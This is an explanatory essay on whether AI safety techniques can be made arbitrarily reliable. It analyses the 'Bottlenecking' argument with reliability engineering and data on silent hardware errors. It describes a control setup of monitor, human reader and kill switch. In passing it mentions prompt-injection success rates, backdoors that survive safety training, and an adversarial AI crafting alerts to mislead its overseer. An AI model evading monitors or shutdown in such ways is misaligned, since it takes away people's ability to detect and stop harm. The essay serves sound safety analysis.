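# Fallible parts in AI safety techniques, and whether any safety method can be arbitrarily reliable

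## What reliability means and how parts combine

An AI safety technique is any method for stopping an AI system from causing harm, whether by training the system, monitoring it, restricting what it can do or shutting it down. Such techniques sometimes fail, and much research goes into making them fail less often. A further question is whether enough care and money could push the chance of failure below any given figure, however small. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that they could not, because safety techniques have to rely on parts that can themselves fail. Judging that claim requires knowing what reliability is and how the reliability of a whole follows from that of its parts.

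Suppose a company lets an AI system write code, send messages and move files on its computers. A second program, the monitor, scans everything the AI system does and raises an alert when something looks dangerous. A person reads the alerts and, if the danger seems real, throws a switch that cuts the power to the machines running the AI system.

For this arrangement to protect anyone, the monitor has to detect the dangerous act and send the alert. The person has to be at the desk, read the alert, judge it correctly and act in time. The switch has to open the circuit. If any of the three fails, the AI system keeps running.

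Industrial plants use the same kind of protection. In an overview of its safety standard IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) describes a loop that runs from a sensor through a "logic solver" to a "final element" such as a valve. Its example is a pressure vessel with a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. In the AI case, the monitor is the sensor, the person is the logic solver, and the switch is the final element. The AI case still lacks a similarly specific statement of what counts as success, such as "Cut the power within one minute of the first forbidden file transfer."

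### Counting failures

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should over a stated period or number of uses. The end of that definition matters more than it seems to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, looked at prompt injection, the trick of feeding an AI model inputs that get round its safeguards. Against models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent and equally good, that would come to only about 7% per try, since 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.5. The same safeguard would then hold 93% of the time or 50% of the time, depending on the number of uses one states. (Real attackers learn from their misses, so their first try may well do worse than 7%.)

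The switch does nothing for months and then has to work once. For parts like this, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed. The monitor runs all day, so a failure rate per hour suits it better. The two measures are connected, because an idle device can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the switch seizes, on average, once in a million hours, and a technician tests it every 200 hours. The chance that it has seized is almost zero just after a test and climbs to about 0.0002 just before the next, averaging 0.0001. With one test a year, the average would be about 0.0044. The standard's notes, which the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces, describe this pattern as a saw-tooth curve. They add that failures caused by the demand itself, which tests cannot find,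 also contribute to the probability.

IEC 61508 sorts protective functions into four "safety integrity levels" by these measures, and Fowler (2022) gives the bands in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*. Level 1 allows a dangerous failure in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For functions that run continuously, level 4 allows between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

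A switch that cuts the power for no reason has also failed, and whether that failure is dangerous depends on what the power was running. In an office, people would lose a day's work, but if the AI system were running hospital ventilators, the power cut itself would be the harm. Fowler counts such spurious operation as a new risk created by the protection. He also stresses that a protective system that never failed would generally still leave some risk, which reliability figures do not include, because it could not deal with every situation. For example, a person who needs five minutes to read an alert cannot stop an act that takes ten seconds, however reliably they read alerts.

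### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a part. A failure is the event in which the system does not do what it should. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until something activates it. For example, the monitor's code might contain a line that crashes the program whenever a message exceeds a million characters. The fault is there from the first day, but the failure occurs only if the AI system writes such a message.

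Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, which may differ from its written specification. For example, the designers might specify that the monitor should flag files leaving the company's network, and the AI system might then persuade an employee to carry the files out on a memory stick. The monitor would meet its specification but still fail, because of a fault in the specification.

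A random fault is a physical fault that strikes copies of a part at different, unpredictable times. Ten identical switches, for example, will corrode at different rates. A systematic fault is a mistake in design, code, settings or specification. Every copy contains it, and the same conditions trigger it every time. If someone sets the monitor's alert threshold too high, ten copies of the monitor will all miss the same act. IEC lists human error among the causes of systematic failure, though this fits a person who has learnt the wrong procedure better than one who falls asleep on a night shift.

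Systematic faults are an important source of failure. IEC's overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery. The study traced 44% of them to the specification, 15% to design and implementation and 6% to installation and commissioning, so roughly two thirds of the causes were in place before the system entered service. The sample is small, and because it includes only incidents, it cannot show how often systems with such faults run without trouble. Still, the breakdown gives little reason to think that worn-out hardware is the main concern.

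*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that systematic faults can be described with probabilities, even though software that fails on an input will fail on it every time, because the inputs arrive by chance. The probability of failure for the monitor with the million-character fault therefore depends on how often messages that trigger the fault turn up. If the monitored AI system, or someone directing it, is searching for a gap in the monitor, the frequency of inputs that cause failures also depends on what the searcher has found out, and a failure probability estimated from last year's traffic may no longer hold.

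### Parts in series

Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, as the company needs its monitor, its person and its switch. The rule in NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, is to multiply the reliabilities. If the parts fail independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

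In a made-up example, the monitor misses 1 dangerous act in 1,000, the person mishandles 1 alert in 100, and the switch sticks 1 time in 10,000. The chain then fails with probability 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.9999, which is about 0.0111, or once in 90 demands.

Nearly all of that comes from the person. A perfect monitor and a perfect switch would only reduce the total to 0.01, while a person ten times as careful would reduce it to 0.0021. Course notes from Auburn University state the general result that a series system is never more reliable than its least reliable part.

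That result holds even when the failures are not independent, because whatever the dependence, the chain's probability of failure stays between 0.01 and 0.0111. The chain fails whenever the person does, so this probability is at least 0.01. It is highest when no two parts ever fail on the same occasion, and it then equals the sum of the three parts' probabilities, 0.0111.

A chain also becomes less reliable as it gets longer. In the Auburn notes, a car has four tyres, each with a 0.995 chance of surviving a 500-mile trip, and the chance that all four survive is about 0.98. A chain of a hundred parts that each fail 1 time in 1,000 fails nearly 1 time in 10. The monitor in the example is itself a long chain that includes a network connection, a database, other people's code and a power supply.

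### Parts in parallel

Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system then fails only if they all fail, which for independent parts has probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is one part's failure probability. Suppose the company hires a second person, who reads the same alerts and can also cut the power. If each person independently mishandles 1 alert in 100, both will mishandle the same alert 1 time in 10,000. NIST treats mixed systems by replacing each group of parts with a single equivalent part, so the pair takes the one person's place in the chain. The chain's failure probability is now 1 − 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999, or about 0.0012, roughly a ninth of what it was.

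A third reader would improve this only to 0.0011. The monitor is now the weakest part, and it stays in series with the readers however many there are, because they all depend on its alerts. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, describes the same limit in an industrial controller with a secondary switch-off, which can handle some failures of the controller's output card but not a failure of the input card. Extra readers also increase false shutdowns. With two people who can each cut the power, false shutdowns roughly double, because either person can do so by mistake.

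Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the parts fail independently, and this assumption affects the result much more here than in the series case. If both readers learnt the job from a manual that tells them to ignore a certain kind of alert, both will ignore it. In the worst case, the second reader fails whenever the first does, so the pair still fails 1 time in 100 and the second reader adds nothing. The true figure could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, or even lower if the second reader is good at catching what the first one misses.

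A spare can also stay switched off until the first part breaks. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average and so has only a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. With a second computer in reserve, the chance of having a working computer throughout the mission rises to 81%. The calculation assumes that whatever turns on the second computer will work, since the spare is useless otherwise.

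### Layers of protection

Defence in depth means arranging protections in layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The monitor, the person and the switch together form one layer, because the layer fails if any of them does. A second layer might be training that makes the AI system less likely to attempt dangerous acts. The psychologist James Reason pictured such layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where each hole is a weakness in one protection. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Bengio and colleagues apply this picture to AI, with training safeguards as the first slice, followed by filters at deployment, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to resist and recover from harm. They grant that every current technique has flaws but hold that layering can offer much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on whether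 the layers have different weaknesses. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, treats a layer as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure, the failure of several layers from one shared cause.

### Being reliable and showing it

A system can be reliable even when nobody has good reason to believe it is. The company's switch may be flawless, but if nobody has ever thrown it, there is little basis for saying so. Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of a dependable system that differ on this point. Under one, the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which is a fact about the system alone. The older definition requires service "that can justifiably be trusted", so there must also be reasons to trust it. This justified confidence is called assurance, and a system's reliability can exceed it.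 According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation*, the standard allows no claim stricter than one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours of operation. That rule limits what people may claim, and a good switch might fail less often. Similarly, a ceiling on safety techniques could limit how reliable they are or how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, and an argument for the second limit would not establish the first.

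## The argument that safety techniques pass through fallible parts

Three papers claim that fallible people and devices limit how reliable AI safety techniques can be. The papers differ on how many techniques the limit applies to and how firm it is, and the most recent makes the strongest claim.

### Three versions of the claim

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne named this argument Bottlenecking in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). The paper argues that safety work may backfire, and it uses Bottlenecking to answer optimists who expect safety measures to improve faster than AI systems become dangerous. Safety mechanisms, it argues, have to pass through "fallible bottlenecks", such as the people who implement them, the regulators who set rules, the programmers who write safety code and the devices that shut down the power. It says that the reliability of these bottlenecks has a "realistic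 hard cap" and that "Arbitrarily high is too much to ask."

A "hard" cap is a limit that nobody could pass with any amount of effort, while a "realistic" cap is a limit on what one should expect from actual people with actual budgets. The paper does not settle which it means. On measures that limit the damage after a failure, it refers to a "fundamental limit" but also calls perfection "likely an unrealistic goal". On learning from accidents, the bottleneck it describes is a limit on speed, because organisations take time to apply a lesson, and a slow organisation might still end up very reliable. At the end, the paper grants that its replies may rest on empirical assumptions that need more investigation.

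Cappelen and colleagues ask for so much reliability because the harm from AI may have no upper limit. Suppose risk is the chance of a failure multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. A failure that kills 10,000 people, the minimum they count as a failure, then carries a risk of 0.01 deaths if its chance is 1 in a million. If a more powerful system could kill ten million people, the chance would have to fall to 1 in a billion to keep the risk the same. The required reliability would keep rising as long as the possible harm did. If the harm has a maximum, however, so does the reliability anyone needs, and a limit on achievable reliability would not trouble the optimist if it were above that level. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that there is a maximum, since an AI system might do worse things to people than kill them all.

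Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne return to the claim in *AI Survival Stories*, which considers four ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI over a few thousand years. One is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI system that aims to destroy them. They object that "most" safety techniques run through fallible bottlenecks, each of which lets some risk through. A human overseer might not notice that an AI system is trying to misuse a weapon, and a shutdown switch always has some chance of failing. They also list AI lie detectors, which try to tell from a model's internal workings whether it believes what it says. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, but they also call the barriers to perfect safety "in principle" barriers, which is a stronger claim than saying that reliability is capped in practice.

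Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that all safety techniques depend on fallible bottlenecks, and that "this means that safety techniques cannot be arbitrarily reliable". They cite Cappelen and colleagues for this, but replace "most" in the original with "all" and omit the word "realistic".

The claim about bottlenecks is one of several reasons Dung and Mai give for relying on layers of protection instead of a single technique. They also point out that attackers can still get language models to break their rules, and that Hubinger and colleagues found standard safety training was not enough to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Dung and Mai could therefore still argue for several layers without the claim about bottlenecks.

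### The argument in four premises

None of the three papers sets the argument out step by step. A version that would deliver Dung and Mai's conclusion needs four premises:

1. Every safety technique depends on some part that people make or run, or that is a physical object.
2. Every such part can fail.
3. There is a floor, some probability above zero, and nobody can push the failure probability of any such part below it.
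4. A technique is never more reliable than a part on which it depends.

If all four are true, no technique can have a failure probability below the floor, and so none can be arbitrarily reliable.

### What counts as a part

Premise 1 is hard to deny if "part" has a broad meaning, since every technique runs on computers that somebody built. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention one kind of oversight that might escape their objections, in which God, aliens or the operators of a simulation watch over humanity and step in. Apart from that case, the claim that all safety techniques pass through fallible parts is about as defensible as the claim that most do.

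However, a technique can depend on a person every time it is used, or only when it is built. The person who reads a monitor's alerts has to judge each one correctly, while the programmer who wrote the monitor had to get the code right once. If the code has no fault, it no longer matters that the programmer might have made one. Suppose 1 programmer in 20 leaves a serious fault in a monitor. Then 19 companies in 20 have a monitor without such a fault, and sending more alerts won't introduce one. A reader with the same error rate would miss a dangerous act once every 20 alerts on average.

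Three of the four bottlenecks that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne list are implementers, regulators and programmers, who do most of their work before the technique goes into use. A programmer's fallibility therefore makes it hard to know whether a monitor is sound, but it doesn't limit how reliable a sound monitor can be. Updates complicate this, since each one is a new chance to make a mistake.

People might also hand the oversight to other AI systems. In a symposium on *AI Survival Stories* in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Dung pointed to futures in which well-behaved AI systems restrain badly behaved ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were happy to add this as a fifth way for humanity to survive. People would no longer be needed at the alert desk, but premise 1 would still be true, because AI overseers run on hardware and somebody has to train them.

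None of the objections answered in that response concerns Bottlenecking. Svarc defended the prospects of alignment, Vredenburgh argued that the paper had left out some kinds of risk, and, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred looked for a better route to a ban on advanced AI. Published work has therefore done little to test the premises directly.

### From "can fail" to a floor

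Premise 2 is true of every person and every device anyone has ever met. Premise 3 is a much stronger claim, and the difference is easier to see in symbols. Write p(x) for the failure probability of a part x. Premise 2 then amounts to

p(x) > 0 for every part x,

while premise 3 amounts to

there is a number ε > 0 such that p(x) ≥ ε for every part x.

If engineers could build a switch that fails 1 time in 10, then one that fails 1 time in 100, then 1 in 1,000, and so on without end, every switch could fail, but for any probability above zero, some switch would fail less often. Premise 2 would be true and premise 3 false, so "techniques cannot be arbitrarily reliable" does not follow from "devices are susceptible to malfunction" without a further reason. Dung and Mai do not give one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assert a cap on reliability, which amounts to premise 3, but their only support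 for it is the list of fallible parts.

It is easy to argue that the failure probability has a very low floor. If the world's matter and time are limited, so is the number of switches anyone could ever build, and the failure probability of the most reliable one is the floor. But that probability might be 1 in a billion billion, which would make no difference to any decision about AI. The argument works only if the floor is high enough to affect such decisions, and none of the three papers estimates how high it is.

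A high floor on the error rate seems most believable for people, but even their unpreventable errors have to be separated from the errors they currently make. As a made-up example, suppose a person who reads alerts collapses at the desk once in a forty-year career, and a replacement takes ten minutes to arrive. That career has about 70,000 working hours, so nobody would be able to read roughly 1 alert in 400,000 when it arrived. If the same person mishandles 1 alert in 100, almost all of those errors have other causes, such as boredom, poor training or badly written alerts. A company can do something about these causes, though perhaps not very much. Finding out how much would take studies of people at work, because the answer doesn't follow from the fact that people are fallible.

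The possibility that the AI system will work against its safeguards may be a better reason to expect a high floor on the failure rate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be even harder to control. A person who mishandles 1 in 100 ordinary alerts might mishandle nearly every alert that a clever opponent designs to mislead them. But this reason depends on the opponent's skill, not on the general fallibility of people and matter. It also applies to some safeguards more than others, since the AI system's skill would not make a circuit breaker it cannot reach any more likely to fail.

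### Spare parts

Premise 4 holds for parts in series but fails for parts in parallel, such as two people who read the same alerts and can each cut the power.

One could defend premise 4 by defining a bottleneck strictly, as a part the technique cannot work around, so that no technique can be more reliable than its bottlenecks. But premise 1 then has to say that every technique contains such a bottleneck, and finding a fallible part in every technique would not show that. Neither of the two readers is a bottleneck, because each can cover for the other.

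Another defence is to count both readers together as one part of the chain. The technique cannot do better than this combined part, so premise 4 holds. Premise 3 is then harder to defend, because it has to mean that no number of readers, however a company chooses and trains them, could get below the floor. If each reader mishandles 1 alert in 100 and their errors are independent, the probability that k readers all fail together is 0.01ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that copying parts and taking majority votes can make a machine far more dependable than its parts, provided that the parts fail rarely enough and independently. A floor for a single reader is plausible but doesn't limit a technique that uses several, while a floor for the whole stage would limit the technique but needs its own argument.

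Shared causes of failure could supply the missing argument. Suppose that 1 alert in 5,000 is so misleading that anyone who learnt the job from the company's manual will dismiss it. Then at least 1 alert in 5,000 will be missed, however many readers there are. The company could add a second manual by a different author, a second monitor and a second switch, but both monitors might look for the same list of forbidden acts, and the same managers might be able to turn off the whole arrangement because it costs too much. A defender of premise 3 has to find something like this that all the spares have in common and nobody can duplicate.

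Dung and Mai's own arithmetic shows that dependence on fallible parts does not by itself rule out arbitrary reliability. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent and harm requires all ten, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion, and adding more such techniques would bring it below any given figure. Yet the whole stack depends on people who write code and on devices that break, just as each technique in it does. Dung and Mai also warn that real techniques may fail in the same conditions, in which case ten could be no better than one. That is a much better reason to expect a limit than their sentence about bottlenecks.

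Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne combine fallible protections in the same way. They treat their four ways of surviving as slices of Swiss cheese and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, humanity's chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show that a cap on how well oversight works would not by itself cap humanity's chance of survival.

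### Four meanings of "arbitrarily reliable"

People who call a safety method "arbitrarily reliable" might mean that it never fails, that some design could bring its probability of failure below any given figure, that people could achieve this with the money, time and institutions they have, or that they could show they had achieved it. The argument has to prove something different in each case.

| Meaning | Premises 1 and 2 must show | Premise 3 must show | Premise 4 must show |
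|---|---|---|---|
| It never fails | Every technique has parts that can all fail together | Nothing | Nothing |
| Some design gets below any probability one names | Every possible design has a stage that can fail | No amount of improvement or duplication gets that stage under a fixed floor | The technique cannot get round that stage |
| People can do this with real budgets, time and institutions | The same, for designs that people could pay for and run | Cost, time or organisation keeps that stage above a floor that matters | The same, for designs that people could pay for and run |
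| People can show that they have done it | Nobody can rule out a fault in some stage | Evidence cannot justify a claim below some figure, whatever the true figure is | Doubt about that stage carries over to the whole technique |

The argument easily shows that no safety technique is infallible. Even two hundred readers could all fall ill on the same day. But nobody expects aircraft or bridges never to fail, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not really expect it of AI either. In their preprint, they count oversight as successful if the risk is low enough for humanity to survive for many thousands of years, which is demanding but well short of perfection. Similarly, Dung and Mai mention Arvan's argument that perfect alignment is provably impossible, but even if he is right, alignment that fails once in a trillion uses might still be possible.

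The idea that some design could get below any figure one names is much harder to refute. Engineers may use a different design for each figure, so refuting the idea requires showing that some figure is out of reach of every possible design, including those nobody has thought of yet. A long record of failures would not show that, because it covers only the designs people have tried. It would take a law of physics or a mathematical theorem, and the three papers offer neither for the parts they list.

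The premises are easier to believe with real budgets, and the phrase "realistic hard cap" fits this case best. Cost alone can put a floor under the failure rate. An engineer who had worked for large cloud providers described this in a comment on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The engineer wrote that after about "three nines" of reliability, meaning 99.9%, costs rise much faster than reliability, and teams also end up with missing features and slower changes.

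This is one person's experience with systems that were not critical for safety, and rising costs put a floor on the failure rate only when the budget is fixed. The number of nines a company can then afford depends on how steeply costs rise. Suppose the first nine costs $10,000 and each further nine costs ten times as much as the one before. With $1 billion, a company can afford five nines. If the cost only doubles with each nine, it can afford sixteen.

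To refute the claim that people could show a technique to be that reliable, the argument must establish a limit on the evidence they can have. The programmer's fallibility matters a great deal here. A company may well own one of the 19 in 20 monitors that are sound, but it cannot claim a failure probability of 1 in a million without good reason to think its monitor is not one of the flawed ones.

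*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, makes the more sweeping claim that for highly expressive models, it is computationally intractable to verify that alignment error is below any practically meaningful threshold. Alignment error is roughly how far an AI model's behaviour strays from what people want. Even if the proofs are correct, they apply only to techniques that rely on verifying the behaviour of such a model, and testing a circuit breaker doesn't require that. They also wouldn't show that the models behave badly, since a model could be safe even if nobody can verify it.

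### Whether high-reliability engineering carries over

Byrnes wrote his post partly to answer Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of safety practices from other fields "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of smart people had ever made. Byrnes does not claim to be an expert on reliability, but from 2015 to 2021 he worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

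In his account, the engineers first work out exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. They build a model that predicts the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of each component. Then they compare the model with simulations and laboratory tests, looking for measurements it did not predict. They assemble the device with great care, in an organisation that investigates faults and near misses. The sensor package worked on the probe, although nobody could test it inside the sun's atmosphere first.

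This method allows for fallible parts. The model includes the chance that each component fails and what happens if it does, and the engineers respond with spare parts, safety margins and inspections.

Byrnes thinks the method fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what the most capable people do, because nobody can take the first step. His example is an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented it. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had specified.

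Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law, because a clever system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. An AGI that obeyed the spirit of the list would solve that problem, but he sees no reason why it would be easier to build than one that obeyed the single rule "Don't do bad things." He also argues against relying on trial and error in safe tests, because a world full of AGIs acting on their own would differ too much from any such test.

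He still believes AGI needs this kind of engineering because it would have to work the first time, like the probe. He supposes the specification would have to cover an AGI's motives instead of its actions, but he does not know how anyone would write it. He thinks AI companies lack the ability, the culture and the time to do such work, and that they mostly don't even want to.

If Byrnes is right, people may be unable to make AGI reliable, or to show that it is, with their current institutions and knowledge. Cappelen and colleagues do not give this reason for a ceiling on reliability. The weak part here is the specification, which better switches or more careful programmers would not repair. But Byrnes treats this as a problem that people have to solve, and he does not argue that they never could.

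Others expect more from existing practice. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how their experience with critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, could support AI developers' safety frameworks.

Several commenters on Byrnes's post wanted to apply the method to something smaller than a whole AGI. One proposed making a single response from a language model 99.99% reliable against certain kinds of attack. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter thought a data centre full of AI systems would provide useful redundancy because the 99.9% that behave well could police the rest. That would help if the systems failed independently, but copies of one model are likely to share its faults.

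Troynikov suggested concentrating on the machines an AI system depends on. Even if nobody can predict what the system will do, engineers can build a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts the power to its data centre. The method that Byrnes describes would suit this switch well, because the switch is simple and its whole job can be described in one sentence. But somebody still has to decide when to throw it, and the person caused nearly all the failures in the company's chain. That person, or a monitor replacing them, has to recognise a dangerous act by a system whose proper behaviour nobody has been able to specify.

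## How computing hardware fails

Cappelen and colleagues list malfunctioning devices among the fallible bottlenecks, but do not say how often malfunctions occur. Some figures exist for computer chips, because companies that run hundreds of thousands of machines have searched them for faulty chips.

### Defects, wear and radiation

A processor contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that together do its arithmetic. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) draws on the servers of Facebook, now Meta, to explain how processors fail. The design may have a flaw that shows only in a rare operating state. The factory may etch a few transistors badly, or a signal may reach the next circuit slightly late and produce a wrong bit. Other chips pass the factory's tests but fail weeks or months later because of an electrical weakness. The most heavily used parts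 of a chip can degrade before the rest, and after its rated life the whole chip starts to wear out. A design flaw is a systematic fault, while bad etching and wear are random faults.

Radiation can also flip a bit in a chip with no defects. When a high-energy particle such as a cosmic ray or a neutron hits a memory cell, it can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset. The cell is undamaged and works normally once the computer writes a new value to it. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, cites an estimate by British radiation experts that aircraft memory could have suffered around 60 bit flips per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November 2025 solar storm. Radiation at cruising altitude was then nearly ten times its usual level.

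A computer that repeats a calculation after a particle strike will almost certainly get the right answer the second time. But a defective circuit may give the same wrong answer every time, so the computer has to repeat the calculation on a different circuit to catch the error.

### Crashes and silent errors

If the computer running the company's monitor crashes, the monitor stops sending its regular status messages, a technician notices, and the company can pause the AI system until the monitor is back. According to the abstract of *Cores that don't count*, a Google paper, most system software relies on processors failing in this visible way. But a chip can also return a wrong answer and keep running, with nothing in its logs to show the mistake. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5.

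Both kinds of failure occurred while Meta was training its language model Llama 3, according to the log it published in 2024. The run used 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 6 of them to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

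That is one interruption of any kind per six years of running time on a single GPU, and one known case of silent corruption per 400 years. The 6 cases of corruption include only those that stopped the job and that somebody then traced, so the true number may be higher. Failures came every few hours because the run depended on thousands of chips, and a failure in any one of them could stop it. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a projection of about 14 minutes between failures for a run on 131,072 GPUs.

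### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting memory repairs most bits that flip while stored. It stores extra check bits with the data, chosen so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. Richard Hamming published a code in 1950 that uses this method on four bits of data.

The memory puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and keeps positions 1, 2 and 4 for the check bits. Each check bit looks after one group:

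| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To store the data 1011, the memory needs check bits of 0, 1 and 0 to make every group even, and the full word is 0110011. If a particle then flips position 6, the word becomes 0110001. When the computer reads the word, the memory counts the 1s in each group. Group 1 has two, which is even, but group 2 has three and group 4 has one, which are odd. Adding the numbers of the two odd groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit. The memory flips it back, and the program receives the right data.

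This method fails when two bits in the same word flip. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 4 come out odd, and the memory flips position 5, which was correct. One more check bit, covering the whole word, lets the memory distinguish two flips from one and report the double error, though it cannot repair it. Server memory commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data for this purpose. Three flips in one word can still look like a single flip, in which case the memory makes a wrong repair and reports nothing.

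Error correction is very effective against radiation. Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research that put the error rate of one kind of unprotected memory at 50,000 per billion hours, or one every 2.3 years for each device. Error correction reduced that rate a thousandfold.

However, the check bits protect a number only from when the computer writes it to when it reads it back. If the arithmetic unit computes 2 × 3 as 5, the memory stores 5 with matching check bits and later returns it without detecting an error. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) adds that error-correcting memory does not help when a particle strikes the processor's own registers and cache, which hold the numbers it is working on. Some processors have separate protection for parts of these, but Dixit and colleagues found that it does not cover every block of a data-centre processor.

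### What Google and Meta found in their machines

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "mercurial cores" in Google's data centres. A core is a unit in a processor that carries out instructions, and a mercurial core sometimes carries them out wrongly. The paper reports on the order of a few such cores per several thousand machines, but gives no exact rate. *Issue #273* of SRE Weekly, a newsletter for engineers who run online services, highlights one core that made a mistake whenever it encrypted data and the matching mistake whenever it decrypted them. Encrypting and decrypting a file on that core would have returned the file intact, so such a test would have missed the fault, but decrypting the encrypted file on any other core produced gibberish.

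Meta's engineers ran a large library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, or very roughly 1 per 1,000 machines. The tests may have missed others. Earlier studies, most of which were about radiation or used artificially injected faults, had suggested that silent processor errors were far rarer.

Meta discovered one of its faulty processors because files were disappearing from a database. The software unpacked a compressed file only if its size was greater than zero. The processor calculated a size of 0 for some files that weren't empty, so the software skipped them. Engineers found no sign of trouble in the machine's logs. After a long search, they traced the errors to core 59, which returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³. It made the same mistake each time they tried, but it calculated 1.1⁵² and 1.1⁷⁸ correctly.

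Core 59 gives wrong results only on certain inputs, just as the faulty line of code crashes the monitor only on very long messages. So a fault in 1 machine in 1,000 does not mean that 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong.

### Silent errors in training large models

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because tests showed silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The software performed every operation in a fixed order, and all the healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the hardware.

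In one part of the model, the worst of the faulty machines got about 3% of the numbers wrong on average, while several made no errors there. Each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The effect on a single step was small, as the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. Over many steps, however, the weights drifted away from those of the healthy copy, even though the training loss, the error score that engineers watch during training, stayed almost identical to the healthy copy's.

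The drift was mostly harmless by the researchers' measures. When they trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Shuffling the training data differently would have changed the answers at least as much. But the loss on one faulty machine jumped shortly before the end of training, and its model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

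Some of the machines passed their tests at first and began to fail only after a period of use. One machine made errors at every training step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very few when they compared results after each part of the calculation. The researchers think the extra comparisons reduced the load on the chips, which made errors less frequent. A test that puts less load on a machine than its real work does may therefore miss faults that appear in use.

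In these small experiments, one faulty machine did all the computing for a model. In a large run, it would be one among thousands. But large runs last for months, and Ma and colleagues report Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

Newer studies mostly inject errors, which lets researchers choose where an error occurs but may not reproduce what real defects do. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected intermittent errors while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some errors behaved like harmless noise, but others made the loss jump or permanently changed the weights. The researchers limited the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious. This works better for intermittent errors than for a defect like the one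 in core 59, which would also corrupt the repeated step.

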